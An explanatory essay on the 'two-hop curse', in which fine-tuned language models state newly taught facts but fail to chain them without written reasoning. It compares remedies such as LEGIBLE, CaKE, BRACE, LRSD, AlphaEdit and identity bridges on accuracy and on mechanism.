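A trained model can learn a new fact through fine-tuning and state it perfectly, yet fail to combine it with another. This failure is known as the two-hop curse, after the original title of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces. One pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing.

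For 450 such pairs, the training text also included the combined question, to teach the models to chain the facts. For another 243, it included only the single facts. On these 243 pairs, the models answered the single questions almost perfectly. They did well on the combined question when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The failure does not seem to come from the models storing the second fact in a lower layer than the first. If training placed facts in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12–24, and the model still failed.

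The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, perhaps because they could then link Russ to Showing directly. A more telling exception came when researchers attached invented people to real things. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written reasoning, and about 65% when the question named the real thing instead of the person. No text could have linked the invented person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts.

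Balesni and colleagues suspect that the described entity has to serve as both an output and an input. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but looking up Hay's birthplace requires a representation that works as an input. Writing the name down turns the output into an input, and this step is missing when the model reasons without writing.

### What fine-tuning does to a description

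Shi's experiments on altered facts, in which three models stated the new facts almost perfectly but combined them only about 30% of the time, make it possible to check this suspicion. Shi measured how far the state at the end of a description lay from the state the original model produces when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence:

distance = ‖description's state − name's state‖² / ‖name's state‖²

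The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so a distance of 0 is a perfect match. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, roughly where later tokens stop drawing information from the description, the description's distance to the new entity rose from 0.70 to 0.79 after the edit, so fine-tuning had moved the description slightly away from the entity it was supposed to describe.

Shi also checked whether the description's state was nearer to the new entity or the old one. It was nearer to the new one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 37–38% afterwards. So if a model has learned that a Japanese-born person is now a citizen of Latvia, it will say "Latvia" when asked, but at "the country of her citizenship" its state will usually still be closer to Japan. (The 23% is a reminder that the comparison is crude, since the model had no reason to favour the new entity at that point.)

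The wrong answers are consistent with this explanation. Some were correct for the old entity. For example, a model that had learned that gelato comes from Portugal gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. In other cases, the model repeated the newly learned word, such as answering "England" when asked for a head of state. These repetitions made up 25–56% of errors, depending on the model and the training method.

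### Training the description to match the name

Shi proposes a remedy called LEGIBLE, which adds two terms to the usual training objective. Training lowers the total

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary next-word prediction loss, computed here on a sentence that states the new fact and on six paraphrases of it. L_read is the distance defined above, between the description's state and the state for the new entity's name. L_keep is the average distance that the states for descriptions of three other entities have moved from their positions before training. The weight w, which Shi set to 3, determines how much the two added terms count.

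One of the edits makes Brian O'Nolan, the Irish novelist who wrote as Flann O'Brien, the author of Shakespeare's *The Comedy of Errors*. LEGIBLE handles it as follows:

1. The original model reads "This is about Brian O'Nolan", and its layer 24 state at the end of the name becomes the target.
2. The model supplies a noun for the relation, such as "author", which gives descriptions like "the author of *The Comedy of Errors*".
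3. Training teaches the model to state the new fact and pulls the last state of each description towards the target.
4. Meanwhile, L_keep holds the descriptions of three other works' authors in place.

In a toy version with two numbers per state, suppose the target is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25, and the description starts at (0, 3). The squared difference is 3² + 1² = 10, so L_read is 10/25 = 0.40. The other three descriptions haven't moved yet, so L_keep is 0 and the added terms come to 3 × 0.40 = 1.2. After some training, the description reaches (3, 3) and L_read falls to 1/25 = 0.04. Suppose one of the other three has drifted from (4, 3) to (4, 2) and the rest haven't moved. L_keep is then 0.04/3, or about 0.013, and the added terms come to 3 × 0.053 = 0.16.

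The test question was where the author of *The Comedy of Errors* was educated. Qwen2.5-7B answered "Oxford University" after plain fine-tuning. After LEGIBLE, it answered "University College Dublin", where O'Nolan studied, although the training text never mentioned his education.

On 213 questions of this kind, accuracy was 71% in Qwen2.5-7B, 62% in Llama-3-8B and 63% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 30% in all three after plain fine-tuning. Under a stricter scoring rule, which rejected answers that also named the described entity or the old answer, accuracy was 50%, 45% and 53%, compared with 11–21% after plain fine-tuning. Most of the test questions worded the description differently from the training data, and the models did about as well on those. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17% to 49%. The score was 67%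 when the question named the real thing.

The edits also damage some of the model's other knowledge. After a single LEGIBLE edit, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the right answer for 66% of the facts it had known about other entities with the same relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

#### What the description has to match

Any extra training signal at the end of the description could have produced the gain, so Shi changed only the target. The ranges cover the three models.

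| Target for the description's state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new entity's name, read in a neutral sentence | 62–71% |
| The point where the model is about to copy the name from earlier text | 49–67% |
| The model's own state when the prompt contains the new fact | 25–32% |
| The name's input vector, before the first layer | 25–27% |
| The direction that makes the model output the name | 22–23% |
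| A different entity's name, read in a neutral sentence | 15–23% |

The output direction did worse than no target, which supports the idea that being ready to say a name isn't enough. Balesni and colleagues had already tried two similar targets, one that made the name decodable with the logit lens and one based on its input vector, and neither helped. The second row makes the contrast between saying and reading less clear, because the state there works nearly as well even though the model is about to say the name. Presumably that state still contains what the model gathered when it read the name a few words earlier.

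Shi also compared 18 variants of training in Qwen2.5-7B, many of which never targeted the description. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of layers in which the description's state was nearer to the new entity than to the old one. One variant used AlphaEdit, which edits early MLP layers at the describing entity, where models seem to store much of what they know about it. It reached 53% accuracy on the 213 questions without any training on descriptions. A description can therefore come to match the name as a by-product of storing the fact in a suitable place.

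#### Facts the model already knew

LEGIBLE was more accurate on altered facts than the unedited models were on their original facts (51–54%). But the two results involve different entities, and the facts about the new entities may have been easier.

Shi used LEGIBLE to train Qwen2.5-7B on facts it already knew, one at a time, then asked about the described entity using a second relation and a wording that were both absent from the training. On 203 questions for which the model knew both individual facts, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. After training, the model correctly answered 37 of the 50 questions it had missed, but missed 10 it had previously answered correctly.

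Plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57%. Training the model to state a true and familiar fact made it worse at using that fact in a chain. When Shi taught the model all 213 facts at once, accuracy was 81% with LEGIBLE and 62% with fine-tuning.

The improvement doesn't spread to other descriptions. After Shi rewrote 120 facts with the same relation, accuracy on that relation's other facts rose only from 54% to 56%. The models evidently didn't learn a general way of turning descriptions into names.

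### Other explanations and remedies

#### Practice at reasoning

Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to how information moves from the description to the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, they could decode the described entity at the last token of the question in 53% of correctly answered cases, but in only 19% of cases where the model failed every question through that entity. Copying the description's state to the last token usually fixed more of these failures than back-patching did, which suggests that the model had represented the entity but had not moved that representation to the token where it answers.

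Their remedy, CaKE, trains the model to use that route. For each new fact, another language model writes exercises that include a temporary clue. For example, one exercise states that Japan is coloured green and asks for the capital of the green country. On multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of altered facts, Llama 3 8B reached 57% accuracy with CaKE and 28% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Shi found a much smaller advantage on two-hop questions, 75% against 71% in Qwen2.5-7B, and none on the 213 questions in which a new fact came first. In 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for that model, the answer was the newly taught word. For example, if the new fact is that the official language of Japan is Korean, the answer to a question about the official language of the country where sushi originated is "Korean". The description still refers to Japan, so the model needs the new fact only for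 the last step. CaKE's exercises may well help the model give a new answer in unfamiliar contexts, but they did not move the description's state towards a newly described entity.

In a related method by Gao and colleagues, the model writes its own multi-hop questions and answers them with the new fact in its context. The method scored 34–38% on the 213 questions.

#### Shared wording

BRACE (Tang et al., 2026) tries to make a model represent an entity consistently by changing the training text. In sentences about both facts, it adds descriptors from one shared pool to every mention of the entity, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". The shared wording is intended to lead to the same representation.

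In Shi's comparison, BRACE reached 36–37%, and descriptions were no closer to the new entity than after plain fine-tuning. But Shi had to adapt BRACE, which was designed for two invented facts, because one of the facts in this comparison was real. Shi also had to remove any descriptor that revealed the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well BRACE works in its original setting.

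#### Moving information between layers

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled 97–100% of the facts but could chain only 5–18% of them. The researchers argue that the network stores the new facts in the wrong layers.

Dai and colleagues then copied the describing entity's state from one layer to another within the same question, much like back-patching. At the most effective layers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on biomedical chains from 12% to 50%. Copying a state from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19%, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain. The best states came from both early and late layers and worked when moved to the middle. Moving a state up from an early layer shouldn't have helped if late resolution were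 the whole problem.

Their training method, LRSD, makes the middle layers resemble the later ones. It adds this term to the loss, calculated at the tokens of the describing entity:

L_LRSD = ‖middle state − late state‖² / ‖late state‖²

The late state is a fixed target, so this term adjusts only the layers up to the middle one, though the ordinary loss can still change the later layers. LRSD raised accuracy on chains by 95% relative to plain fine-tuning in two small Qwen2.5 models, and by about 20% in two small Llama models. After plain fine-tuning, these models had chained only about a tenth of the biomedical facts, so they probably still got most questions wrong even when LRSD nearly doubled their accuracy.

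LRSD did worse than plain fine-tuning on Shi's 213 questions. It also damaged unrelated knowledge, of which Llama-3-8B retained only 7%. Shi used LRSD's published settings on larger models and a different kind of fact, and the weight in those settings may have been too high for them.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | 54% | 51% | 52% |
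| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-written questions | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| BRACE | 36% | 37% | 36% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

All these figures come from the developer of LEGIBLE, who chose the questions on which it should do best. AlphaEdit, the strongest rival here, did poorly on other questions, where the altered fact was about an entity that the question described but didn't name. It answered only 2–12% of them correctly, while LEGIBLE answered 73–94%.

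#### The identity bridge

A much simpler remedy is to teach the model that an entity is itself. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained small models on single invented facts, without any chains of facts. This training doesn't require a model to represent an entity such as "Shakespeare" similarly as an answer and as a prompt. The researchers ran a test equivalent to replacing "Shakespeare" in "Shakespeare, birthplace" with the model's state for "*Hamlet*, author", and the model couldn't find the birthplace.

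They then added examples whose prompt and answer were the same entity, taken from the middle of a chain. With these examples, called identity bridges, the models answered nearly all chains correctly when there was only one first relation. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine.

This looks like a cure for the mismatch between descriptions and names, but Lin and colleagues show that it can work without any description being resolved. They analyse a one-layer model in which each word of the prompt contributes a fixed score to every possible answer, and the model adds the scores up. A made-up example shows how this can work:

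| | Shakespeare | Marlowe | Stratford | Canterbury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamlet* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| author | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| birthplace | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| *Hamlet* + author | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Hamlet* + author + birthplace | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The model gets both answers right, but only because "*Hamlet*" already raises Stratford's score slightly. This comes from the identity examples, which teach the model to give "Shakespeare" a high score when it reads "Shakespeare". The same input also has to give Stratford a high score, so the model learns to raise the two scores together. Training tends to reuse such patterns, so when the model learns to raise Shakespeare's score for "*Hamlet*", it raises Stratford's as well. Lin and colleagues prove that this happens in their one-layer model, and that chains fail without the identity examples.

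*Feature Resemblance* proves a similar pair of results for another simplified model but explains them differently. In its explanation, the identity examples align the entity's representation as an answer with its representation as a prompt, which is much closer to resolution. Both mechanisms may be possible. In Lin and colleagues' standard GPT-2 models, the hidden states for descriptions stayed apart from those for names. With smaller initial weights, or stronger pressure to keep weights small, the two sets of hidden states moved closer together and the models performed better with many relations.

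Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on real single facts. Where this helped a model answer a question that chains facts together, it also made the correct answer more probable after a prompt that left out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel was born. They see this as a sign that the model links the novel directly to the city. But the model could instead guess that the prompt means the novel's author and work out who that is, as it might with "The spouse of Imagine is".

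Missing identity examples can't easily explain the two-hop curse in large models. These models learn to repeat words during pretraining, as Lin and colleagues confirmed for OLMo 2, but they still fail to combine two newly learned facts.

### Telling bad writing from bad reasoning

Inserting the name's hidden state at the end of the description can distinguish between two explanations for a failed second hop, provided that the model can answer when the prompt contains the name. If fine-tuning stored the fact badly, the second hop should work once it receives this better representation of the entity. If the model can't do the second hop from a hidden state at all, the insertion won't help.

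For altered facts, Shi's results suggest that accuracy depends mainly on which entity's state the model writes. Inserting the new entity's state brought accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions to 35–45% in Llama-3-8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B, depending on the training method, compared with about 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. Inserting the state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Conversely, in models trained with a version of LEGIBLE, putting the old entity's state back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

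In the eight-layer model, by contrast, descriptions were interchangeable and could be used in other chains, so the first hop worked. Chains with an unpractised second fact began to work only after the upper layers learned to look that fact up from a hidden state.

For two invented facts learned by fine-tuning, either explanation is still possible. In the 213 questions, the second fact came from pretraining. Shi also tested chains in which both facts were newly taught, and LEGIBLE answered 85–89% of them correctly. But the answers were newly taught words, and plain fine-tuning already got 81–89% of questions with such answers right, so the model may not have needed the description. A better test would be to insert the state for "Hay" at the end of "Russ's spouse" and ask for the birthplace. If the model then answered "Showing", the original failure would be in resolving the description. If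 it still failed, the more likely cause would be that the model can retrieve the second fact only when it reads "Hay" as a word.
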